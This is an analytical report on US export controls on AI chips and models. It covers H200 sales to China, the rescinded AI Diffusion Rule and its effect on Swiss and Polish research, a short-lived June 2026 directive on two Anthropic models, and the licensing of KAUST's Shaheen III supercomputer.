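The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 of the approved chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The approved total is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the records count chips regardless of speed and the approvals began in December 2025, before the rule existed.

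Critics have focused mainly on the buyers. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four companies the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr points out that the Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after they had received their licences. Critics also complain that the approvals were rushed. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter say the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are already investigating the licensing, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

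Far fewer chips seem to have arrived in China than the United States approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The next month ByteDance and Tencent each had about 10,000 H200s, though the United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

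Chinese policy accounts for much of the difference. Beijing wants the companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so that Chinese chipmakers have customers at home. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes China admitting the chips under its own import licences. Regulators have also told companies they can ship H200s to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a US export licence for China can cover it.

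Nvidia does not seem to expect a change soon. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the company forecast no data-centre revenue from China when the first H200s arrived. Nvidia's outlook of 17 November still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So the American performance limit is no longer the main obstacle to H200 sales in practice. A Chinese buyer now needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments, and the Chinese government has been stricter.

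### The performance gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied Nvidia chips up to 2025 and calculated how far the limits held Chinese buyers back. They divided the TPP of the B300, the fastest Nvidia chip available in the United States, by that of the fastest chip Nvidia could sell to China under each policy.

| Policy | Fastest chip for China | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 limits | A chip with the H100's TPP, such as the H800 | 3.54 times |
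| Limits in force in early 2025 | H20 | 23.6 times |
| After approval of the H200 | H200 | 3.54 times |

The top and bottom figures are the same because the H800 and the H200 have the same TPP. But the H200 has more than twice the link speed of the H800 and over 40% more memory bandwidth. The gap in computing power per dollar fell less steeply, from 5.16 times with the H20 to 2.57 times with the H200.

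These ratios compare single chips, so they overstate the disadvantage of a company that can afford more of the weaker chips and understate that of a country that cannot get enough of them. The calculation also assumes that the controls work and that companies not covered by them don't supply comparable chips. The gap has grown since then because Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, to American cloud companies.

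### DeepSeek and other large companies

Large Chinese companies ordered chips in bulk during the year in which the A800 and H800 were legal to sell to China. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. For most of this period, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in data centres outside China.

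DeepSeek is the best-documented case because it publishes details of its hardware. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), its engineers describe a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that they built in 2021, before any limit applied. The company trained DeepSeek-V3, the model that made its name, on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that comes to:

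6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's pre-training run used about half the compute of the 70-billion-parameter example. DeepSeek reports that it took 2.66 million H800-hours, or 54 days. H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would have needed about 2.3 million hours, so DeepSeek did nearly as well on the restricted H800. This was partly because it did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. DeepSeek estimates that the whole run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

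According to DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company used 512 H800s to train R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before answering. It tried out the training method on a smaller model with A100s.

These reports are weak evidence that the limits failed, although many commentators took them as proof. DeepSeek bought its A100s before there were any limits, and its H800s existed because of a loophole that BIS closed in October 2023. The reports do show that a rule aimed at links between chips could not stop a skilled company from training a leading model. They show much less about the stricter 2023 limits, whose effects would appear only as those older chips became outdated.

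DeepSeek's later statements suggest that the shortage did begin to matter. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the problem was never money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company acknowledged that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributed this to less training compute. Limited pre-training compute is a plausible explanation for this weakness, though a developer may prefer to blame its hardware.

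Even the small H200 deliveries of 2026 provide more compute than most research uses. With 10,000 H200s, ByteDance or Tencent could in principle train the 70-billion-parameter example model in about 18 days.

### Chinese universities

Universities had no comparable stockpile. Tender records that journalists collected in January 2024 show that Tsinghua University bought about 80 A100s after the October 2022 rule, and Harbin Institute of Technology bought six. Some restricted chips still reach China illegally, but purchases of this size are too small for a university to train large models. Tsinghua's 80 A100s have the combined TPP of about 25 H100s, and DeepSeek used roughly 80 times as much to train V3.

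The January 2026 rule suits companies better than universities. A seller is unlikely to arrange laboratory tests, customer screening and sales accounts for an order of eight chips. Universities with military ties may be unable to qualify. Other universities could more realistically rent time from a company that has licensed H200s, but the exporter must then include them in the list of remote users it gives the US government.

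If a licensed buyer rents out its chips, both the buyer and its customers need BIS's approval to transfer the weights (the trained parameters) of a model trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence. This condition could matter more to researchers than the paperwork. A research group that follows it literally could not release an open-weight model, although publishing weights is normal in Chinese AI research and lets other groups check and build on the work.

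The Chinese government could make access easier or harder. In January 2026, while customs officers were turning H200s away, the government was reportedly discussing exemptions for research and development and for universities, according to CNAS. The deliveries known as of August had gone to large technology companies.

It is unclear how much research the limits have prevented, because convincing evidence is scarce. Universities in most countries have far fewer chips than large companies, so low chip counts at Chinese universities don't show the effect of the export rules. Counts of Chinese papers or models don't show it either, because Chinese AI research was growing quickly before 2022 and much else changed at the same time, including the arrival of ChatGPT. A convincing study would compare Chinese groups that depend on large amounts of compute with similar groups in, say, Japan or South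 Korea, from before October 2022 until well after it. It would also test whether the Chinese groups fell behind more in compute-heavy topics than in topics that need little compute.

The evidence about companies is better. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other American suppliers. The affected suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. The study covers many kinds of goods and does not directly examine AI research. But if chip sellers behave the same way, universities could lose access to hardware they are legally allowed to buy.

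### The security case

BIS justified the 2022 limits by citing the use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. This argument has two versions, and the evidence for them differs.

One argument for the limits is that China's armed forces use American chips. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's purchasing records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. This is good evidence that the military wanted American chips, but weak evidence for limiting national supply, because an army that needs a few hundred chips can probably get them in a country that has hundreds of thousands.

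The other version is about scale. If the most capable AI models give a country a military advantage, and training them takes enormous amounts of compute, then a country with less compute will have weaker models or get them later. CNAS, which relies mainly on this argument, estimates that the capped H200 sales would give China twice the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre at the end of 2025, and nearly as much as OpenAI then had in total. It considers that enough to train models that match or exceed the best American ones of the time.

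It also argues that civilian and military AI are hard to separate in China, citing research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Of the organisations that had won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military, nearly three quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. As CNAS acknowledges, American firms do military work too, so the finding mainly shows that banning sales to military buyers is no substitute for limiting total sales.

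Chinese developers' accounts of their own chip shortage support the argument about scale. The claim that a lead in AI models would bring a lasting military advantage is weaker, because it depends on how quickly armed forces adopt the models and how soon others copy them. CNAS itself expects the American lead in computing power to widen if exports stay at a fixed level, because American capacity has been growing about threefold a year. On that view, the H200 sales reduce the lead but don't end it.

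### Huawei and the case that limits speed up substitutes

The main objection to the limits is that they create customers for Nvidia's Chinese competitors, above all Huawei. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the limits with Britain's attempts to keep its textile machinery secret during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop the United States and continental Europe from building their own industries. They see little evidence, past or present, that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long. They also report that Chinese companies are catching up quickly in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts.

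Huawei's chips can train large models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Huawei's own engineers did this work, though, and customers have had a harder time. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend to run models.

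The larger problem is quantity. CNAS's calculations imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three quarters of the H200's TPP, which is not a great handicap. But CNAS expected all Chinese factories to produce only about 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, slightly fewer than the world's largest data centre alone had at the end of 2025. That estimate is the average of two very different forecasts, one of 300,000 910Cs and the other of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a faster model. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that Huawei's production capacity would fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

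Whether the limits speed up Chinese chip production depends on what is holding it back. If Huawei could make more chips but lacked buyers, keeping Nvidia out would help it directly. The lower forecast assumes instead that Huawei uses all the high-bandwidth memory it can get and still cannot make enough chips. In that case, losing Nvidia's chips does not increase Chinese output in the short run. It may do so later, because guaranteed customers make it safer to invest in new factories, and because researchers who have to use Ascend chips improve the software for later users. Nvidia's position owes a lot to its own software, CUDA, which most AI researchers learn first.

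Events in 2025 and 2026 count against the idea that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, the Chinese government told companies not to buy it, and when the H200 followed, it let in small batches. James reports that Chinese chips were taking over the market by then. The Chinese government evidently wants a domestic chip industry whether or not Nvidia may sell in China. Critics of the limits can reply that the limits convinced it to want one. China had been funding its chip industry long before 2022, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019, but Chinese technology companies kept buying from Nvidia for as long as they could.

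## The 2025 plan for national chip quotas and its effect on Switzerland and Poland

Despite the limits on sales to China, Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where sellers needed no licence. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, but exempted a few countries and gave most of the others a quota.

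The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before sellers had to start complying on 15 May 2025. No seller ever had to follow the quotas, so they affected only plans.

### Three groups of countries

The most favoured group was the United States and 18 other places. Ten were EU members: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A buyer there needed no licence if its headquarters and any ultimate parent company were also in the group and it certified that it would not pass the chips on to others. BIS said it chose places whose governments had acted against diversion (the resale of chips to forbidden users) and whose companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not explain why it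 left out any particular country.

The least favoured group was Macau and Country Group D:5, for which nothing changed. All other countries, about 120 according to Hmaidi and Chang's *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, fell into a middle group. The group included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and Singapore, along with most of Africa and Latin America.

### What a middle-group country could buy

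| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| National quota | 790 million in total through 2027 | 49,900 |
| National quota with government assurances | up to 1,580 million through 2027 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, per company and country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

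Under the small-order exception, a seller could ship chips without a licence if the buyer's total for the calendar year stayed within the limit. The seller had to notify BIS and deal directly with the final owner rather than through a distributor. These orders did not count towards the national quota.

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its quota, and refuse after that. The quota was a single total for three years, so a country could use all of it in 2025 and then get no more until 2028. BIS could raise the quota by up to 100% for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips. A licence normally lasted one year, and each application had to include a firm purchase order, so a university still preparing a tender could not reserve a share of the quota. Companies that ordered sooner might use it all first.

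Data centre owners that met security conditions could get more chips through a standing approval as validated end users. Companies from favoured countries could get one approval that covered every country in the middle group. Companies with this approval had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in favoured countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

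Companies from the middle group could apply for a national version, with a separate limit for each company in each country. By 2027, one such company could own more than six times the national quota in a single country without using any of that quota. The quota therefore limited what buyers could get without accepting the full set of American security conditions, not a country's total compute.

A university computing centre that owned its chips could in principle also apply, but it would have needed approval from four US federal departments. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, it would also have faced close scrutiny of its efforts to stop depending on Chinese suppliers. Many institutions had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap.

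### The limit on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would presume denial for the middle group, although companies based in favoured countries could store their own models in those countries under security conditions. The licence requirement also covered models that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US export controls.

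BIS chose training compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, and it promised to consider better measures. It exempted open-weight models of any size. It knew of none trained with 10^26 operations or more, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights, including for small groups that study AI safety, outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also train an open-weight model further without making it subject to the controls, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the original total, whichever was higher. Closed models less capable than the best open one were exempt too, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

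Foreign users could still send requests to any closed model over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on this kind of access.

CSIS thought the exemption might push developers in the middle group towards open publication. But it also thought these developers would probably have to rent the chips for such a large run, and that a cloud company might refuse the job because they could not prove before training that they would publish the result.

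### The case for quotas

BIS argued that every export of chips or weights increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy. Checks on individual buyers had not stopped the Chinese subsidiaries. Hmaidi and Chang point out that a national cap discourages a country from reselling chips to China, because the country has few to spare. The quota also gave large buyers a reason to accept American security conditions in return for more chips.

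Besides improving security, BIS wanted to preserve the United States' lead in AI and to have time to study each generation of models before the largest clusters and the weights of the best models spread around the world. It set the limits for national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size of the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It said ordinary buyers would still be able to develop any model "short of the frontier".

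The 2025 quota was somewhat looser than that. If a country put all 49,900 H100-equivalents in one data centre and ran them at 40% of their peak, it could reach 10^26 operations in about 59 days. But few governments could have claimed every chip in the national quota for a single project.

### Alps and the Swiss reaction

Switzerland's main research computer, Alps, belongs to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which unveiled it in the autumn of 2024. It has 10,752 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. Each one combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU that has the same TPP as an H100, so the total is:

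10,752 × 15,832 ≈ 170 million TPP

This is 22% of the national quota and more than six times the yearly limit on small orders. But BIS planned to count only exports from January 2025, so Alps itself would not have used any of the quota.

The computing centre's associate director, Maria Grazia Giuffreda, said that it had enough chips for the time being but that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade, for example between 2028 and 2032. Nobody could tell how serious this would be, because BIS had set no quotas beyond 2027 and planned to review them every year.

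Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, was already having trouble planning chip purchases. He and his colleagues were trying to estimate how many chips they would need over the next five years, which he called "impossible to plan" without knowing whether their orders would go through.

Swiss politicians were mostly puzzled by the rule. The economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said the government first had to understand why the United States had put Switzerland in the second category, and asked whether the purpose was to slow the country's development. His officials had already begun talks with the American authorities to keep the rule from hindering research, according to Swissinfo's *US restricts Switzerland’s access to AI chips*. Rahul Sahgal, who runs the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, expected research institutions to be among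 the hardest hit and feared that American companies with research centres in Switzerland would invest less there.

The most specific warning came from CH++, an association that promotes scientific expertise in Swiss politics. CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* converts the quota into about 16,500 chips a year and calculates that the country's 20 largest companies could use up 60% of one year's share with only 500 chips each. (Swissinfo gives 16,500 as the total for all three years, which is a third of the correct figure.)

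This calculation overstates the problem. The rule set no yearly share, and 10,000 chips are a fifth of the three-year quota. More importantly, 500 H100s have a combined TPP of 7.9 million, well within the small-order exception. If each company had bought its 500 chips directly from the seller, the purchases would not have counted towards the quota.

### Apertus

In the same months, Swiss researchers were using Alps to train Apertus, a language model developed by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the computing centre. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Apertus is more open than most open-weight models because its developers also published the training code and the methods they used to prepare the data.

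The larger version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it matches the 70-billion-parameter example used earlier and took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The main run lasted roughly three months and used more than 6 million GPU-hours, an average of about 2,700 chips, or a quarter of Alps. Each chip therefore performed at most 290 trillion useful operations per second, just under 30% of its peak, compared with 40% in the example. The machine had mainly run scientific simulations, and its engineers were new to training jobs of this length.

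EPFL's *Apertus* gives a total of over 10 million GPU-hours on the Alps supercomputer, including time for models for particular scientific fields. Few universities can give one project that much computing time.

Even so, the AI Diffusion Rule would not have prevented a model like Apertus. A buyer could get 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, enough to train the larger version in about five months at the efficiency the Swiss engineers achieved. The rule's limit on weights was set at 10^26 operations. Apertus used about a sixteenth of that, and as an open-weight model it would have been exempt anyway. All of Alps, running at 40% of its peak and doing nothing else, would need about nine months to reach that threshold.

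Apertus was not among the best open-weight models when it came out. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that it usually scored below Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and OLMo-2-32B on knowledge and reasoning. A lack of pre-training compute is probably not the main reason, because Llama-3.3-70B has the same number of parameters and was trained on a similar number of tokens, and OLMo-2-32B has fewer than half as many parameters. Differences in the training data and later training stages are more likely causes. However, Apertus beat Llama at translating between German and six varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a newer version from the same institutions, also trained on Alps.

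### Poland and the division of the European Union

The rule put only 10 of the 27 EU members in the favoured group, although CH++ complained that almost every other European country had unrestricted access. The other 17 were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004. Poland and the Baltic states had been among the strongest supporters of American security policy in Europe, and CSIS expected them to feel bitterly slighted. CSIS suggested that the United States had looked for countries whose export enforcement matched its own, rather than simply rewarding loyalty.

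In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, written for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) assessed the quota's consequences for Poland. They considered the short-term effects minor. They estimated that Poland had around 5,000 advanced GPUs, mainly in universities and research centres. The quota would let the country add about 50,000 more by the end of 2027, which they thought would probably be enough to train an effective generative model.

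Their concern was the longer term, when they expected 50,000 chips to be too few for Polish companies to build leading models. Poland might then have to import the best ones. Large foreign companies might also build fewer data centres in Poland because of the 7% limit. Both effects could set back the government's digital strategy for 2035. They also noticed a possible loophole in the exception for small orders, since it was unclear how the United States would stop someone from splitting a large order among several fictitious companies.

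The European Commission objected to the rule's division of the EU. Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued in January 2025 that selling chips to the entire EU was in America's interest. Hmaidi and Chang write that the rule could distort the EU's single market because a cloud company with customers in Austria, for example, might put its data centre in Germany, where it would need no permit.

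The quotas were less of a threat to researchers than to cloud companies, because researchers can use machines in other countries remotely. Buyers in favoured countries had to certify that they would not rent organisations outside the group enough compute to train a closed model above the 10^26 threshold, but they could rent out smaller amounts. The largest of the EU's shared supercomputers are in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, all favoured countries, so a Polish group could have kept using them for any training run that a university was likely to attempt.

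### A fixed quota and a moving frontier

CSIS's main technical criticism was that the quota, like any fixed limit, would tighten as chips improved. It calculated how many chips of each generation would add up to the same TPP:

| Chip | National quota | Yearly small-order limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 50,000 | 1,700 |
| B200 | 21,988 | 742 |
| GB300 | 13,193 | 449 |

These figures can mislead, because 13,193 of the newest chips have the same combined TPP as 50,000 H100s. A country that bought the newer chips instead would have the same computing power and would probably spend less on electricity. It would still lose ground to the leaders, because their clusters were growing every year.

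Under the rule, a whole country's quota at the start of 2025 was 1.25 times the limit for a single national validated end user. By 2027, it would have been only 16% of that limit, which BIS had set about a year behind the frontier. CSIS recommended revising the quotas every year and creating an intermediate group of countries with higher quotas.

For most universities, though, the national quota would hardly have mattered. According to the Polish estimate, the country's universities, research centres and companies together had about 5,000 advanced chips, so very few of them were likely to need more than 1,700 H100-equivalents in a single year. Any that did could still get a licence while the quota lasted.

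The small-order limit put national computing centres at a disadvantage because BIS applied it to each owner. Ten universities that each bought their own cluster could get ten times as much computing power as one centre that served all of them. This would have hindered large-model research, which needs many chips in one place. The Swiss computing centre is part of ETH Zurich, so the two might have had to share one limit. With small orders from 2025 to 2027, they could have bought less than half the computing power of Alps, the centre's supercomputer. A full replacement would have needed a licence and used 22% of the national quota. BIS would probably have approved it unless companies had already used too much of the quota.

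Defenders of the rule also argued that few countries would notice it, because more than 75% of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the other favoured countries. CSIS replied that this ignored countries with large plans, especially Malaysia and India, and that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". CSIS feared that middle-group countries would gradually design their own chips or build on Chinese open-weight models.

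CSIS acknowledged that the rule would have helped some buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. They had needed a licence for every purchase of an advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one.

### Withdrawal

On 13 May 2025 the US government announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. CSIS had expected the Trump administration to keep the rule and probably expand it, and Hmaidi and Chang had also thought it would survive.

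The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was also a rule, which the government should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the original rule, including the control on model weights, in the same November 2026 rule that limited remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

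Neither the Swiss computing centre nor the Polish analysts reported a lost or delayed order. The limit never applied, but for about four months researchers in the middle group had to plan without knowing how many chips they could buy, and Swiss officials spent time negotiating over it.

### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

The next American attempt to control AI models themselves targeted two specific models instead of using a compute threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for all customers to make sure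 it complied. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

The government was worried about a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

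On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the whole order. In a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), the department said a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

The directive and the AI Diffusion Rule restricted different things:

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Directive, June 2026 |
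| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covered | Weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Two named models, including use over the internet |
| Who needed permission | Depended on the destination and the company's headquarters | Every foreign national, wherever they were |
| Notice | Four months | None |
| Outcome | Never enforced | In force for 18 days |

A developer could check in advance whether a planned model would reach 10^26 operations, but nobody outside the government could have predicted the directive from a model's size. The directive also treated allies and rivals alike. Canada was in the favoured group in 2025, but in June 2026 a Canadian researcher at an American university needed the same permission as a Chinese one.

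The directive's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, did not treat remote use of software as an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that all developers would know the limit.

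Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that the episode proves other countries can lose access to the best models within days. They recommend open-weight models as one safeguard, since a group that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own machines. But they add that this safeguard also carries political risk, because the strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies and nearly every country lacks the means to train a leading model at home.

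## KAUST in Saudi Arabia: a university supercomputer under a US export licence

Switzerland could buy the chips for Alps without an American licence. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university on the Saudi coast of the Red Sea, needed one for the same type of chip. Its supercomputer, Shaheen III, has 2,800 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, about a quarter as many as Alps:

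2,800 × 15,832 ≈ 44 million TPP

These chips, running at 40% of their peak, could train the 7-billion-parameter example model in 21 hours and the 70-billion-parameter one in about 66 days. KAUST ordered them in 2022 and took ownership in October 2025.

### Three years from order to ownership

KAUST chose the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in September 2022, a few weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its first limits on AI chips. According to insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’* (2022), KAUST expected the whole machine to be running in 2023. A year later, Lee (2023) told other supercomputer users in *HPC AI Activities at KAUST and the Middle East* that the ordinary processors were still due in 2023 but the Grace Hoppers would follow in 2024.

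The processor part started on time. It suits simulations of weather or combustion but is far too slow to train a large language model. KAUST's *ShaheenIII Introduction* (2025) gives it a theoretical peak of 39.6 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second). Even at that speed, which no real job reaches, training the 70-billion-parameter example would take about five years. Less precise arithmetic would shorten the training, but not enough to make it practical.

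In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to much of the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia. The written policy favoured KAUST, because applications for buyers there started with a presumption of approval, but the chips still did not come into use in 2024. In a *Shaheen user announcement*, apparently from September 2025, KAUST warned its researchers that the GPU part of the supercomputer would not start that year either.

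Two months later, in *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer*, KAUST announced that it had taken over the chips from HPE in October, in compliance with the conditions of a BIS licence. The statement does not give the licence's conditions or date, or explain the delay. Alps, which uses the same chip, opened in the autumn of 2024. Based on this rough comparison, the licence might account for about a year of KAUST's wait, and the rest could be ordinary delay in supplying a new product.

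### Worries about Chinese partners

Some KAUST staff told the university's leaders they were concerned that its links with China put its access to the chips at risk, according to *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*, a Financial Times article (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, 2023). The immediate cause of their concern was AceGPT, an Arabic language model that a KAUST mathematician, Jinchao Xu, had developed with two institutions in Shenzhen. In addition, 20% of the university's students, 34% of its postdoctoral researchers and 9% of its faculty were Chinese.

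KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and had not run on its existing supercomputer, Shaheen II. KAUST also said it strictly controlled access to its computers. The article quotes people who feared an American reaction but no American official who had threatened one, so it is weak evidence that the Chinese links caused the delay.

Edward Byrne, who became KAUST's president in 2024, signalled that the university would put American technology first and would cut ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. A licence requirement can therefore influence a university's choice of partners before officials make a decision.

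### Who uses the chips now

KAUST planned to open the GPU part to its faculty in early 2026 and named Arabic language models as one of the first uses. The chips seem to be in use, since a flyer dated 24 June 2026, KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), explains how to log in, submit jobs and check a project's remaining hours. Neither the flyer nor the longer online guide, KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*, names a project or gives usage figures, so it is hard to tell how busy the machine is or how much of its time goes to language models.

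Users have separate accounts for this part of the machine and reach it through a virtual desktop on KAUST's own servers. The storage is encrypted, and access is restricted while a user is travelling in a D:5 country, such as China. The licence may require these precautions, but KAUST does not give a reason.

Each user can have up to 64 GPUs and, to request more, must show that the program runs well on a larger number. On 64 GPUs, training the 7-billion-parameter example would take about 38 days, and the 70-billion-parameter example almost eight years. The default queue stops every job after 24 hours, so a researcher training the smaller model would have to save it and resume training nearly 40 times. A KAUST researcher who wants to train a large model therefore needs the university to approve more GPUs, even though the American government has already licensed the hardware.

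In June 2026 KAUST was also offering its researchers time on Orix, a rented cloud cluster with 64 H100s and 64 H200s. Applicants must explain why the campus equipment is inadequate. According to the application form, KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026), only full-time staff, students and postdoctoral researchers may log in, and they may not use it for any project with outside collaborators, "whether formal or informal".

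Researchers who want to buy their own hardware also go through an export review. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* applies to any member of the university who requests a high-performance GPU, even a single one for a desktop workstation.

### The October 2024 terms of use

KAUST's *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024) contains the most detailed public rules on access. They cover Ibex, a separate cluster that KAUST has used for AI, and the CPU part of Shaheen III. They do not cover the Grace Hopper chips, which arrived a year later with their own licence conditions. The access rules for those chips could be stricter or looser.

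| | Processor part of Shaheen III | Ibex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research fields | Listed fields only | Any field, unless export rules or a licence forbid the work |
| KAUST faculty | Submit a detailed proposal | Have access automatically |
| Outside users | Home organisation needs KAUST's approval first | A KAUST committee decides on GPU access, after screening |
| Unused accounts | Closed after 60 days | Stay open as long as the person's KAUST account |

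The listed fields include desalination, clean combustion, crops, climate, materials, health, computational biology and "data science and engineering". AI is not named, though training a language model would probably count as data science. A linguist whose work is not computational might struggle to find a field that fits.

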